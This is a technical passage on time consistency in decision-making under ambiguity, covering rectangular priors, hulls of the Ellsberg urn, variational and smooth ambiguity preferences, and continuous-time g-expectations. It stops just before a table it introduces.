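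The one-step models can also depend on what has happened so far. Another of Epstein and Schneider's examples is a series, such as income, that tends to return to zero at a speed the decision-maker does not know. Suppose the next value is on average between 0.5 and 0.9 times the last one. For someone who wants the series to be high, the worst forecast is −9 after a value of −10, and 5 after a value of 10. This person therefore acts as if bad times last longer than good ones.

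Lim and Park use a similar freedom in statistics. They attach a set of beliefs to each possible data outcome and let Nature choose the worst belief after the data arrive. The sets need not come from Bayes' rule, and could be confidence regions, for instance.

### The hull of the three-colour urn

If a modeller starts with a set that is not rectangular, the same recipe produces its hull. In the urn, the original set puts the probability of green between 1/6 and 1/2. After the message "not green", prior-by-prior updating puts the probability of red between 2/5 and 2/3. The hull pairs every value $p$ in the first range with every value $q$ in the second:

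$$P(\text{red})=(1-p)q,\qquad P(\text{blue})=(1-p)(1-q),\qquad P(\text{green})=p.$$

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022) work through this whole urn example in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*. The table lists the four corners of the hull as numbers of balls out of 90, with the chance of winning each bet.

| Red | Blue | Green | In the original set | $f$ (red or green) | $g$ (blue or green) |
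|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 45 | Yes | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 45 | 15 | Yes | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 18 | 27 | 45 | No | 7/10 | 4/5 |
| 50 | 25 | 15 | No | 13/18 | 4/9 |
| | | | **Lowest value** | **1/2** | **4/9** |

The value of $f$ stays at 1/2 because its worst composition was already in the set, while the value of $g$ falls from 2/3 to 4/9, as in the backward calculation. The hull does not change any of the updated sets, so $f$ still has the higher value after "not green". It now has the higher value at the start too, so the preference no longer reverses.

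But with the enlarged set, the decision-maker values bets as if anywhere from 18 to 50 balls could be red, even though they know that exactly 30 are. The value of a bet on red alone drops from 1/3 to 1/5, although its odds are still known exactly.

Adding fewer models does not work. Bastianello and colleagues show that if only the 18-red composition is added, $g$ is still worth 2/3 at the start and the reversal remains. Adding only the 50-red composition makes the choice between $f$ and $g$ consistent, but a bet on red alone is then worth 1/3 when calculated directly and 1/5 when calculated backward.

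### Possible laws and the set behind a preference

Epstein and Schneider defend the hull by distinguishing between the probability laws that a person thinks possible and the set of priors that represents the person's preferences. The hull is the second set. It reflects both the person's beliefs and how they reason, including their use of backward induction, so it does not have to match what they believe about the urn. On this view, someone can be sure that there are 30 red balls and still choose as if the number were uncertain.

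Epstein and Schneider apply the distinction to the set of all models within a fixed relative entropy of a reference model, which is a common way of describing distrust of that model. This set is not rectangular, because a model that departs far from the reference after one message has to stay close to it after the others. They would keep the set as a description of the possible laws, derive its one-step models and use the hull to make choices. They know of no intuitive choice that this would rule out, but admit they cannot prove there is none.

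They do not defend the result for the urn, and accept that ambiguity can make time consistency problematic in such settings. The difficulty arises only when people have intuitive preferences between payoffs that next period's information will not determine. The bet $g$ is an example, since its outcome is still unknown after the message "not green". Bets on the message itself avoid the difficulty because the message determines their payoffs.

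The distinction answers the objection that the hull misdescribes beliefs, but not the objection about choices. A person who turns down $g$ for $f$ gives up a known chance of 2/3 for one that may be only 1/2, and nothing they think possible about the urn explains that choice.

### Choosing the hull deliberately

Could a decision-maker avoid this by using only some of the original priors? Riedel and colleagues study someone who receives a set of possible laws as objective information and selects a set of priors to use. For the urn, they show that staying inside the given set is too restrictive. Suppose the selected set contains two priors, one giving blue a probability of $b$ and the other $b'$. Pasting the second onto the first after "not green" gives red a probability of

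$$\frac{\tfrac13+b}{1+3b'} .$$

Every prior in the given set gives red probability 1/3, and this fraction equals 1/3 only if $b=b'$. So a time-consistent person who uses only priors from the given set must use a single prior, and is no longer averse to ambiguity.

The selected set must therefore include some priors from outside the original set, and Riedel and colleagues use two axioms to restrict which ones. First, when the information is a single law, the decision-maker uses that law. Second, when two plans depend only on the next message and one is at least as good under every law in the updated information, the decision-maker ranks it at least as high. Together with time consistency, these axioms keep the selected priors inside the hull, but the decision-maker does not have to use all of it. For example, the decision-maker could consider only compositions with 25 to 35 blue balls and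 use the hull of that smaller set. This would value $f$ at about 0.611 and $g$ at about 0.606, so the decision-maker would still choose $f$, but the loss on $g$ would be much smaller.

Bastianello and colleagues give conditions that lead to the whole hull. Their decision-maker consults a panel of experts, each with one prior. If all the experts agree that one policy is better, the decision-maker follows them, and otherwise chooses by the worst case. To restore time consistency, the decision-maker may enlarge the panel, subject to two coherence conditions:

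- after any message, the new panel must keep every ranking on which the old one would then have been unanimous;
- before the message, it must keep every unanimous ranking of policies whose payoffs the message settles completely.

The largest panel that satisfies both is the hull. Each new expert gives the messages the same odds as one of the old experts and, after any message, agrees with an old expert, though which one can depend on the message.

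Neither condition guarantees that a unanimous ranking of policies will survive a message that leaves their outcomes uncertain. Bastianello and colleagues illustrate this with a government facing a new virus, which may be extremely deadly, a false alarm or a seasonal flu. Locking down will make the government popular only if the virus is deadly, and staying open only if it is not. All the epidemiologists put the probability of a deadly virus at 1/3, so they agree that staying open is better. Their probabilities for a false alarm range from 1/90 to 59/90. Before choosing a policy, the government will learn whether the virus is a flu.

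With the hull, the worst-case chance of success is about 0.04 for staying open and about 0.12 for locking down, so the government locks down against the advice of every expert it consulted. One of the priors it has added puts the probability of a deadly virus at about 0.96. Bastianello and colleagues regard the lockdown as the more cautious policy, but it is hard to see why a government should rule out staying open because of a prior that every expert rejects.

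Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, also derive the whole hull. They separate objective preferences, on which all the given priors agree, from the subjective preferences that guide choice. Their consistency axiom requires subjective preferences to follow objective ones where this cannot cause a reversal. Their caution axiom concerns the choice between a plan whose outcome the next message settles and one that stays uncertain. Someone may strictly prefer the uncertain plan only if all the priors favour it after at least one possible message.

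Their example shows how much the hull can lower the value of a bet. An urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet pays 1 if the ball drawn is blue or yellow, so exactly 50 balls win whatever the urn's composition. Before the bet is settled, the decision-maker learns whether the ball is "red or blue" or "yellow or pink". After either message, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case, there are no blue balls after the first message and no yellow balls after the second. The hull combines these two worst cases, so under it the bet is worth nothing, even though its odds are known to be even.

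Ceron and Vergopoulos reply that the bet looks safe under the original set only because the ambiguity after one message cancels the ambiguity after the other, and that a cautious person who will face that ambiguity should take it into account. This argument is reasonable if the person may have to sell the bet or make another decision after the message. If they will hold the bet until they learn the colour, they are giving up even odds without gaining anything.

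The same urn shows why Riedel and colleagues do not require the whole hull. Someone who knows only that half the balls are red or blue has the same hull as someone who also knows that there are as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink. A person who always used the whole hull would place no value on the extra knowledge.

Lim proposes a test for when the enlargement is legitimate. In the policy study example, the original priors all had an average effect of zero in the target population, but the hull includes priors with a negative average. If the study is perfectly accurate, the hull drops the zero-average condition completely and contains every prior that gives equal weight to the ranges from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. Lim argues that the enlargement brings in beliefs the decision-maker had excluded, so it does not count as extra caution.

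Suppose instead that the decision-maker does not impose the zero-average condition, and gives each range a probability of one half without restricting how that probability is distributed within the range. Approving the policy regardless of the result then has a worst-case payoff of −1 at the start. If the study gets the sign right three times in four, the worst-case payoff is −2 after an unfavourable result and 0 after a favourable one, which again averages −1. Pasting allows a different worst case within each range after each result, but it adds no new beliefs about the effect itself.

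Lim proves that, when all the priors assign the same probabilities to the data, the hull preserves the original beliefs in this way if and only if two conditions hold. The priors must agree on the probability of each range that the data could distinguish, and the models allowed within one range must not depend on those chosen within another. Lim recommends working backward from the data only in such cases. The three-colour urn does not meet the initial assumption, because its priors disagree about the probability of "not green".

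### A set that fits only one schedule of news

The hull also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the first message reveals whether the ball is red, the urn's original set of priors is already rectangular, because every prior gives red a probability of 1/3 and combining different priors produces nothing new. Epstein and Schneider note that the hull built for the message about green is not rectangular for the message about red.

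Making the set work for both messages requires pasting the hull again for the message about red, which widens the range for green from 15–45 balls to 10–54. Pasting again for green widens it further, and the process never settles on a set in which every colour keeps some minimum probability above zero. Lim cites a related 2018 result by Andrew Ellis. If every data outcome is possible under every parameter value, no set built from more than one prior is rectangular both for someone who sees the data first and for someone who learns the parameter first. Lim adds that statisticians often call a set rectangular without saying which order they mean.

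Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whom Ceron and Vergopoulos quote, object that a theory of updating should not apply only where it gives the desired answer and stop applying when the information structure changes slightly. The theory can handle uncertainty about the schedule, but only if the modeller includes it in the tree. Suppose a fair coin, tossed before any message, decides whether the message will be about green or about red. With the hull for the larger tree, $f$ is still worth 1/2, but $g$ is worth the average of 4/9 and 2/3, which is 5/9. The decision-maker then prefers $g$ before the toss and switches to $f$ if the coin selects the message about green. The switch does not violate time consistency, because $g$ remains better if the coin selects the message about red.

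## Making penalties agree across time

When graded penalties replace a set of priors, the decision-maker has a separate penalty function at every point in the tree. Time consistency then requires the penalties at each point to be compatible with those at later points.

Maccheroni and colleagues value a consumption plan $c$ at time $t$ by

$$V_t(c)=\min_Q\Big\{E_Q\Big[\sum_{s\ge t}\beta^{\,s-t}u(c_s)\;\Big|\;\mathcal F_t\Big]+\alpha_t(Q)\Big\},$$

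where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $\alpha_t(Q)$ depends only on the probabilities that $Q$ gives to what can still happen. They call these dynamic variational preferences.

### The no-gain condition

Their condition for time consistency comes from the game against Nature, who picks the model and pays the penalty. Take again the tree with a single message, which reveals one of the events $E_1,\dots,E_n$. Suppose Nature wants the model $Q$. She can choose $Q$ at the start, pay $\alpha_0(Q)$ and leave it alone. Or she can start with a different model $P$ that gives the messages the same probabilities, pay $\alpha_0(P)$, wait for the message, and then pay again to replace the rest of $P$ with the rest of $Q$. The no-gain condition makes the cheapest such detour cost exactly as much as the direct route:

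$$\alpha_0(Q)=\min_{P:\,P(E_i)=Q(E_i)\text{ for all }i}\alpha_0(P)\;+\;\beta\sum_i Q(E_i)\,\alpha_1\big(Q(\cdot\mid E_i)\big).$$

In the three-colour urn, the composition with 50 red, 25 blue and 15 green balls is outside the original set, so choosing it directly has an infinite penalty. But Nature can reach it in two steps with zero penalty. She starts with 45 blue and 15 green balls, and after learning that the drawn ball is not green, she switches to the odds for an urn with 15 blue balls.

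Maccheroni and colleagues prove that dynamic variational preferences are time-consistent if and only if the no-gain condition holds at every point in the tree and the decision-maker updates each model by Bayes' rule. Together, these conditions are equivalent to time consistency of the Nature that the decision-maker imagines. The axioms are close to Epstein and Schneider's. The main change is a weaker independence condition, under which replacing one sure thing in a mixture with another never reverses a ranking, but changing the mixture's proportions may. This lets caution grow with the stake. Maccheroni and colleagues also assume that utility is unbounded.

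### Adding up penalties step by step

The minimum in the no-gain condition depends on $Q$ only through the probabilities of the messages. It is the least that Nature must pay for those probabilities, so call it the one-step penalty and write it $\alpha_{t,t+1}(Q)$. The condition then becomes

$$\alpha_t(Q)=\alpha_{t,t+1}(Q)+\beta\,E_Q\big[\alpha_{t+1}(Q)\mid\mathcal F_t\big].$$

Today's penalty on a model is its one-step penalty plus the discounted average of tomorrow's penalty, calculated with the model's own probabilities. *Convex risk measures and the dynamics of their penalty functions* (Föllmer and Penner, 2006) proves that for risk measures this relation is equivalent to time consistency. Its formula has no discount factor $\beta$ because the financial positions are already discounted.

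The same equation appears as the "cocycle condition" in Bion-Nadal's *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Processes* (2006). Bion-Nadal was the first to prove the equivalence, in continuous time and for risk measures with a stronger continuity property. Föllmer and Penner's version drops that property but requires at least one model that has a finite penalty and rules out nothing the reference model allows. Bion-Nadal's 2006 paper removes this requirement too, and covers random dates, such as the first day a price falls below some level.

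The recursion follows in three steps. To keep the notation short, let $X$ be a single payoff at the end and $\beta = 1$.

1. Substituting the additive condition into the definition of today's value gives
$$V_t(X)=\min_Q\Big\{\alpha_{t,t+1}(Q)+E_Q\big[\,E_Q[X\mid\mathcal F_{t+1}]+\alpha_{t+1}(Q)\;\big|\;\mathcal F_t\big]\Big\}.$$
2. The one-step penalty depends only on the probabilities of the next message, and the inner bracket only on what $Q$ implies after each message. Nature can therefore choose these parts separately.
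3. Choosing the worst continuation after each message turns the inner bracket into tomorrow's value, which leaves
$$V_t(X)=\min_Q\big\{E_Q[V_{t+1}(X)\mid\mathcal F_t]+\alpha_{t,t+1}(Q)\big\}.$$

With consumption in every period, today's utility $u(c_t)$ is added outside the minimum and $\beta$ multiplies tomorrow's value. Conversely, if the recursion holds for every payoff, the one-step penalty plus the average of tomorrow's penalties gives the right value today. Because this sum is convex, it must be the smallest penalty that does so.

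A modeller can therefore choose any one-step penalties, provided that they are convex and continuous enough and that the smallest is zero at each point, and add them up backward from the end of the tree. For example, the earlier coin had no penalty for a heads probability of 0.5, a penalty of 4 for 0.4 or 0.6, and a penalty of 40 for 0.2 or 0.8. If these penalties apply afresh at each of two tosses, a bet that pays 100 if both are heads is worth 44 after a first head, as before, and nothing after a first tail. At the start, a heads probability of 0.4 again gives the lowest value once the penalty is added, so the bet is worth $0.4\times44+4=21.6$.

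The direct calculation also gives 21.6. Under the worst model, heads has probability 0.4 on the first toss and 0.4 after a head, so the mean payoff is 16. The penalty is 4 for the first toss plus 0.4 times 4 for the second, which adds 5.6. In this model the coin stays fair after a tail, because the bet is already lost and a bias would increase the penalty without lowering the payoff.

Rectangularity is the case in which every penalty is zero or infinite. The sum on the right of the additive condition is then zero if $Q$'s one-step model is allowed and its conditional model is allowed after every message that has positive probability under $Q$, and infinite otherwise. So a model belongs to the set exactly when all these parts are allowed, which is the definition of a rectangular set. Maccheroni and colleagues recover the earlier theorem this way, as do Föllmer and Penner.

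Föllmer and Penner also give an equivalent condition in terms of capital. A position is acceptable today if and only if it is the sum of a position that pays off tomorrow and is acceptable today, and one that will be acceptable tomorrow whatever happens. A bank could therefore check a position lasting many periods one period at a time and get the same answer as checking it all at once.

But over an infinite horizon, a valuation can agree across dates and still require too little capital. In one of Föllmer and Penner's examples, each period reveals one more binary digit of a random number between 0 and 1. A position loses 1 if the number is in a certain set $A$, which has positive probability but never fills any interval determined by finitely many digits. If the penalty on each model is the probability it currently assigns to $A$, the additive condition holds, with every one-step penalty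 equal to zero. The penalty always cancels the expected loss, so the required capital is zero at every date, even though the loss may well occur. Föllmer and Penner show that the capital eventually covers every actual loss only if the penalties on relevant models fade to zero as information accumulates. For sets of priors, this happens automatically because the models in the set have no penalty.

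### Relative entropy and discounting

Relative entropy satisfies the additive condition because of its chain rule. The likelihood ratio of a whole sequence is the product of the ratios for its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging under $Q$ gives

$$H_t(Q\mid P)=H_{t,t+1}(Q\mid P)+E_Q\big[H_{t+1}(Q\mid P)\mid\mathcal F_t\big],$$

where $H_t$ is the relative entropy of what remains after time $t$ and $H_{t,t+1}$ is the part due to the next step.

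For example, let the payoff be the number of heads in two tosses, with a fair coin as the reference and a weight of 1. One toss is worth

$$-\log\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12e^{-1}\big)\approx0.38.$$

Working backward, the payoff is worth 1.38 after a first head and 0.38 after a first tail. This is 0.38 plus the result of the first toss, so the value at the start is about 0.76. The direct calculation uses the probabilities of zero, one and two heads and gives

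$$-\log\big(\tfrac14+\tfrac12e^{-1}+\tfrac14e^{-2}\big)\approx0.76.$$

In both calculations the worst model gives heads a probability of about 0.27 on each toss. The mean number of heads is then 0.54, and the penalty adds 0.22.

Economists call a decision-maker with this penalty a multiplier chooser, after the models that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into macroeconomics from robust control. Discounting complicates this, because the general condition multiplies tomorrow's penalty by $\beta$ and the chain rule does not. Maccheroni and colleagues fix this by letting the weight on relative entropy grow from $w$ at the start to $w\beta^{-t}$ at time $t$. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weight is about 1.67 times as large after ten periods. Utility at time $t$ counts for only $\beta^t$ at the start, so the growing weight keeps the penalty constant in first-period units. It does not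 mean that the decision-maker trusts the reference model more as time passes.

A modeller can instead keep the one-step weight constant and use the recursion. This is also time-consistent, but the total penalty is a discounted sum of one-step entropies, so later departures from the reference model receive a smaller penalty.

The entropy penalty is convenient partly because, for payoffs at the end of the tree, its formula $-w\log E_P[e^{-X/w}]$ ranks options exactly as expected utility does with the single prior $P$ and the utility function $-e^{-x/w}$. The ranking is therefore time-consistent for every filtration, which no hull of the urn's priors achieved. But for the same reason, when one reference model covers all the uncertainty, the chooser obeys P2 and cannot make Ellsberg's choices in the three-colour urn. Distrust of the model then has the same effect on choices as extra risk aversion.

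### Why mean–variance valuation fails

Investors often value a payoff by its mean minus a multiple of its variance. This too is a worst case with a penalty, as long as the payoff does not rise too far above its mean. The penalty is a weight $w$ times the relative Gini index,

$$G(Q\mid P)=\sum_\omega\frac{Q(\omega)^2}{P(\omega)}-1,$$

and the value works out as the mean minus the variance divided by $4w$. Maccheroni and colleagues point out that these preferences are not time-consistent.

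An example with $w=2.5$, which subtracts a tenth of the variance, shows the failure. Two plans both pay nothing if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, one pays 2 or 6 with equal probability and the other pays 3.55 for certain.

| Plan | Value after heads | Value after tails | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 6 after heads | 3.60 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 3.55 after heads | 3.55 | 0 | 1.46 |

The gamble is better than the sure payment after heads and no worse after tails, yet it is worse today. You would choose the sure payment now and want to exchange it for the gamble if the coin landed heads.

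The index breaks the additive condition because it splits across time with the wrong weights:

$$G(Q\mid P)=\sum_i\frac{Q(E_i)^2}{P(E_i)}-1+\sum_i Q(E_i)\,\frac{Q(E_i)}{P(E_i)}\,G\big(Q(\cdot\mid E_i)\mid P(\cdot\mid E_i)\big).$$

The no-gain condition requires tomorrow's penalty after $E_i$ to have weight $Q(E_i)$, but here the weight has an extra factor of $Q(E_i)/P(E_i)$. If Nature makes heads less likely than the reference model does, this factor is below 1, which reduces the penalty for also distorting what follows heads. In the example, Nature lowers the probability of heads to 0.3 and then tilts the gamble toward 2. This time the direct penalty is smaller, so the direct value of 1.40 is below the backward value of about 1.48.

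Applying the Gini index separately at each step and adding the penalties backward in time restores consistency. The gamble is then worth 1.48 today and remains worth more than the sure payment. But its value is no longer the mean of the whole payoff minus a multiple of its variance.

### Caution that cannot depend on how well off you are

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) shows that few other kinds of valuation could satisfy the recursion without penalties. The paper considers preferences over endless consumption plans that are recursive, meaning that they are time-consistent, do not depend on past consumption and do not change when everything is delayed by a period. It also assumes monotonicity, which means that one plan is at least as good as another if its consumption stream is at least as good in every state.

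Monotonicity allows a direct valuation $I_0$ of total discounted utility, while recursion gives a one-step valuation $I_{+1}$ of tomorrow's value. Marinacci and colleagues prove that, for both valuations, adding a constant to what is valued must add the same constant to the valuation, a property that is assumed in the definition of a nonlinear expectation. To see why, suppose that an ambiguous plan is exactly as good as some sure stream. If both are delayed by one period and preceded by the same consumption $x$, they must still be equally good, although $u(x)$ has been added to the total utility of each. Since $x$ was arbitrary, the size of the added amount cannot affect how the ambiguous plan compares with a sure one.

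So ambiguity aversion cannot vary with the level of utility. Caution can still grow with the size of a bet, as it did for the coin. But an inheritance that guarantees someone more utility in every state cannot make them more or less cautious about an ambiguous bet measured in utility. Marinacci and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants ambiguity aversion to change with the level of utility while keeping the recursion has to weaken monotonicity.

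If the person also likes to hedge, in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense, both valuations must be worst cases with penalties. Variational preferences are then the only preferences that are both recursive and monotone. This is a strong argument for the penalty approach, but only for someone who accepts the other axioms, and the proof relies heavily on stationarity.

The two valuations must also agree with each other. Let $U$ be total discounted utility from the next period on, and let $U^s$ be the same quantity once the next shock is known to be $s$. Marinacci and colleagues call the following equation generalised rectangularity:

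$$I_0(U)=\beta\,I_{+1}\Big(s\mapsto\tfrac1\beta\,I_0(U^s)\Big).$$

If both valuations are ordinary averages, the equation is the law of iterated expectations. If they are minima over sets of priors, it reduces to rectangularity. An economist could also use the equation as a test, by estimating $u$, $\beta$ and $I_0$ from a person's choices at the start, then checking whether any $I_{+1}$ solves it. If one does, and $I_0$ shifts with constants, the person's preferences are time-consistent.

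In the basic version nobody learns, as if each period brought a new Ellsberg urn. Marinacci and colleagues extend the result to valuations that change with the history of shocks. Both properties still hold, but generalised rectangularity becomes a separate equation for each history.

### Smooth ambiguity

The main rival to worst-case rules in applied work is the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005. It has no minimum. The decision-maker gives each model $p$ a weight $\mu(p)$, as a Bayesian would, but passes the expected payoff under each model through a concave function $\phi$ before averaging:

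$$V(f)=\int\phi\big(E_p[f]\big)\,\mu(dp).$$

The curvature of $\phi$ makes the person dislike options whose expected payoff varies across models. This separates beliefs, represented by $\mu$, from the attitude to ambiguity, represented by $\phi$.

Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, ask when this rule is compatible with both time consistency and consequentialism for a fixed message that reveals which of two events has occurred. The rule is trivially compatible with both if there is no ambiguity about the probability of the message, or if none remains once it arrives. Otherwise $\phi$ must be exponential, $\phi(z)=-e^{-\gamma z}$ up to scale and a constant, which again means that ambiguity aversion does not vary with the level of utility.

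An exponential $\phi$ is not enough for time consistency. If an event has probability $a$ under some model, payoffs within the event are multiplied by $a$ before $\phi$ is applied, so the person is effectively more averse to ambiguity within likely events than within unlikely ones. The beliefs have to offset this exactly, so that the person ranks payoffs within the event the same way for every value of $a$.

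Savochkin and colleagues construct an example in which an event containing two states has probability 1/3 or 2/3. When it is 1/3, the first state's share of that probability is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight. When it is 2/3, the share is 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Beliefs about what follows the event must therefore be more concentrated when the event is more likely. This condition is much stranger than rectangularity, which only requires that the parts of different priors combine freely. In the smooth model, free combination generally breaks consistency.

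A technical condition in the theorem limits how much weight $\mu$ can place on models in which one of the events is very unlikely. It excludes some natural choices, including equal weight on all possible models. Without this condition, logarithmic and power functions can also work for certain unusual distributions, although Savochkin and colleagues doubt that these matter in practice.

When the conditions fail, the familiar preference reversal returns. For the three-colour urn, Savochkin and colleagues give every split of the 60 balls equal weight and use $\phi(x)=\ln(1+x)$ with a prize of 100. At the start, the bet with known odds, $g$, scores 4.21 and $f$ scores 4.17. If the person then learns that the ball is not green and applies Bayes' rule to each composition but leaves the weights unchanged, $f$ scores 3.98 and $g$ scores 3.69.

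One solution is to apply $\phi$ afresh at every step, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji did in a 2009 paper. This version is time-consistent by construction, and applied researchers use it widely. But the initial valuation of a whole plan then usually doesn't have the smooth form for any $\mu$. By Marinacci and colleagues' theorem, a stationary model of this kind will also generally violate monotonicity if $\phi$ is neither linear nor exponential, so it can rank one plan above another that gives a better stream of consumption in every state.

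The problem arises in practice when an investor does not know the average return on a stock. *Time-consistency of optimal investment under smooth ambiguity* finds that the investor will later want to abandon the plan that is best at the start. The best plan that the investor will stick to takes on more risk as time passes.

Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, propose a repair. They rewrite the smooth valuation as a minimum over alternative weights $\nu$ on the models, with a penalty for departing from $\mu$. For an exponential $\phi$, the penalty is the relative entropy of $\nu$ with respect to $\mu$, divided by $\gamma$. They then show that the order of the two optimisations does not matter, so the investor can solve the problem in two stages:

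1. For each $\nu$, find the best trading strategy of an ordinary Bayesian who starts with those weights and updates them as prices arrive.
2. Choose the $\nu$ that makes the resulting value, including the penalty, as low as possible, and follow the strategy that goes with it.

The first stage is time-consistent because it uses a single prior over the unknown return. Borgonovo and colleagues apply the method to fund managers whose pay resembles a stock option, a form of pay that normally encourages risk-taking. Ambiguity aversion shifts the manager's weights toward low returns and reduces investment in the risky asset.

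This makes the problem much easier to solve, but only the Bayesian with the distorted weights is time-consistent. The ambiguity-averse investor has to choose those weights once, at the start, and they depend on initial wealth and the pay contract. An investor who repeated both stages a year later, with current wealth and with $\mu$ updated on the prices so far, would generally arrive at different weights and a different strategy. Relative entropy does not prevent this, despite its chain rule, because the weights after different price histories must all come from one initial $\nu$, whereas the recursion requires that Nature can choose them separately.

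## Continuous time: uncertain drifts and distrust of the reference model

When the steps in a tree become very short, the one-step model at each point reduces to a single number, the drift. The penalty for ambiguity then accumulates at a rate per unit of time, which makes different kinds of caution easy to compare.

### Rival models as drifts

Continuous-time models usually take their randomness from Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk whose steps become smaller and more frequent. $W_t$ denotes its position after $t$ years, starting from zero. Changes over separate periods are independent, and the change over $h$ years is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $h$.

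The ambiguous random walk has a similar limit. Let the walk move up or down by $\sqrt h$ every $h$ years, and let the probability of a rise be $(1+\theta\sqrt h)/2$. Each step then has a mean of $\theta h$, so the walk moves by $\theta$ a year on average. As $h$ shrinks to zero, it becomes a Brownian motion with drift:

$$dW_t=\theta_t\,dt+dW^\theta_t,$$

where $W^\theta$ is a Brownian motion under the rival model. The drift can vary over time and depend on what has happened so far. Under the reference model $P$ it is zero.

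Drifts can be hard to notice. With 250 steps a year, a drift of 0.2 raises the probability of a rise from 0.5 to only about 0.506. The relative entropy between a rival model $Q$ and the reference is correspondingly small. By the chain rule it adds up over time, and each instant contributes half the squared drift:

$$H(Q\mid P)=E_Q\Big[\tfrac12\int_0^T\theta_t^2\,dt\Big].$$

*Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time* (Chen and Epstein, 2002) builds sets of priors from drifts. Every model that gives positive probability to the same events as the reference model corresponds to some drift, so only the drift can be ambiguous in this setting.

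### Choosing the drift afresh at every instant

In Chen and Epstein's framework, the modeller specifies a set $\Theta_t$ of allowed drifts for every time and history. These sets are convex, closed and uniformly bounded, and each contains zero. The set of priors consists of every model whose drift stays inside $\Theta_t$ at every instant.

This set is rectangular because the drifts allowed at one instant don't depend on the drifts chosen at other instants. If you follow one allowed drift until some date and then switch to another, which may depend on the history up to that date, the combined drift is still allowed at every instant, so the pasted model is also in the set.

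The simplest case, which Chen and Epstein call κ-ignorance, allows any drift between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ at all times. Like its counterpart in discrete time, it describes much more ambiguity than an unknown but constant drift. For example, a bet that pays 100 if $W$ is between −1 and 1 after a year is worth about 68 under the reference model. If the drift is constant and between −0.5 and 0.5, the bet is worth about 62 in the worst case. Under κ-ignorance with the same limits, the worst-case drift always pushes $W$ away from zero, and the bet is worth only about 51.

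The allowed drifts can also depend on the data, and Epstein and Ji later used this to add learning about an unknown drift. In their main examples, Chen and Epstein leave out learning, as if every change in $W$ came from a new Ellsberg urn.

### The driver as a running charge

To value a payoff $X$ paid at date $T$, we can work backward as in a tree. Suppose we know how its value a short time $h$ from now depends on the movement in $W$, and let $Z_t$ be the change in that value per unit of movement. A drift of $\theta$ changes the mean of that value by $\theta Z_th$, so if drifts are at most $\kappa$ in size, the worst case lowers the mean by $\kappa|Z_t|h$. The value now is the mean under the reference model minus $\kappa|Z_t|h$.

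As $h$ shrinks, repeating the step leads to

$$Y_t=E_P\Big[X-\int_t^T g(Z_s)\,ds\;\Big|\;\mathcal F_t\Big],\qquad g(z)=\kappa|z|.$$

This is a backward stochastic differential equation. It starts from a known final payoff $X$ and finds its value at every earlier date, whereas an ordinary stochastic differential equation starts from a known position and moves forward. The solution consists of two processes, the value $Y$ and its exposure $Z$ to the next shock. Étienne Pardoux and Shige Peng introduced these equations in their general form in 1990 and proved that they have a unique solution under standard conditions. Peng called the initial value $Y_0$ the g-expectation of $X$. The driver $g$ is the instantaneous charge for ambiguity. It is zero when $Z$ is zero, because the next shock then has no effect on the value.

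Graded penalties work the same way. If a drift of $\theta$ carries a penalty of $c(\theta)$ per year, Nature chooses it to minimise $\theta z+c(\theta)$, and the driver is

$$g(z)=\max_\theta\{-\theta z-c(\theta)\}.$$

This is a Fenchel transform, which *Dynamic Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures via BSDEs* (2023) uses to connect drivers and penalties for losses. With a weight $w$ on relative entropy, the penalty rate is $w\theta^2/2$, so the worst drift is $-z/w$ and the driver is $z^2/(2w)$.

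The properties of the driver match those of the valuation. *Convexity, translation invariance and subadditivity for g-expectations and related risk measures* (2008) shows that a g-expectation yields a convex risk measure exactly when the driver is convex and does not depend on the level of $Y$. Time consistency needs no extra condition. Replacing the final payoff with its value at an intermediate date and solving the equation from there gives the same value today.

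Zheng (2025), in *Representation theorems for dynamic convex risk measures*, proves a converse for time-consistent convex risk measures in a Brownian setting. If such a measure lies between a very cautious g-expectation, with driver $\mu|z|+\nu z^2$, and a very optimistic one, with driver $-(\mu|z|+\nu z^2)$, for some constants $\mu$ and $\nu$, then it is itself a g-expectation, and its driver grows at most quadratically. If the measure is also positively homogeneous, which corresponds to maxmin, the driver grows at most linearly.

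The driver can also allow for optimism. *Dynamic Consistent α–Maxmin Expected Utility* (Beißner and Lin, 2015) gives the worst drift a weight of $\alpha$ at each instant and the best drift a weight of $1-\alpha$. Under κ-ignorance, this changes the ambiguity penalty from $\kappa|z|$ to $(2\alpha-1)\kappa|z|$. Someone with $\kappa=0.2$ who puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case therefore assigns the same values as someone with $\kappa=0.1$ who puts all the weight there. Constant weights add nothing new under κ-ignorance, which is one reason Beißner and Lin let the weight vary with time and events.

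### Linear and quadratic caution

The payoff $\sigma W_T$ shows how a limit on drifts differs from an entropy penalty. Its mean is zero under the reference model, and $\sigma$ is the size of the exposure. A unit move in $W$ changes the value by $\sigma$, so $Z_t=\sigma$ throughout and the charge is constant.

- If drifts are at most $\kappa$ in size, the charge is $\kappa\sigma$ a year, for a total cost of $\kappa\sigma T$.
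- With an entropy penalty of weight $w$, the charge is $\sigma^2/(2w)$ a year, for a total cost of $\sigma^2T/(2w)$.

The closed form for the entropy penalty gives the same answer, since $-w\log E_P[e^{-\sigma W_T/w}]=-\sigma^2T/(2w)$. Under the worst drift, $-\sigma/w$, the mean payoff falls by $\sigma^2T/w$, and the penalty adds back half of that.

The table uses $\kappa=0.2$ and $w=25$ over one year, so that the costs are equal at an exposure of 10.

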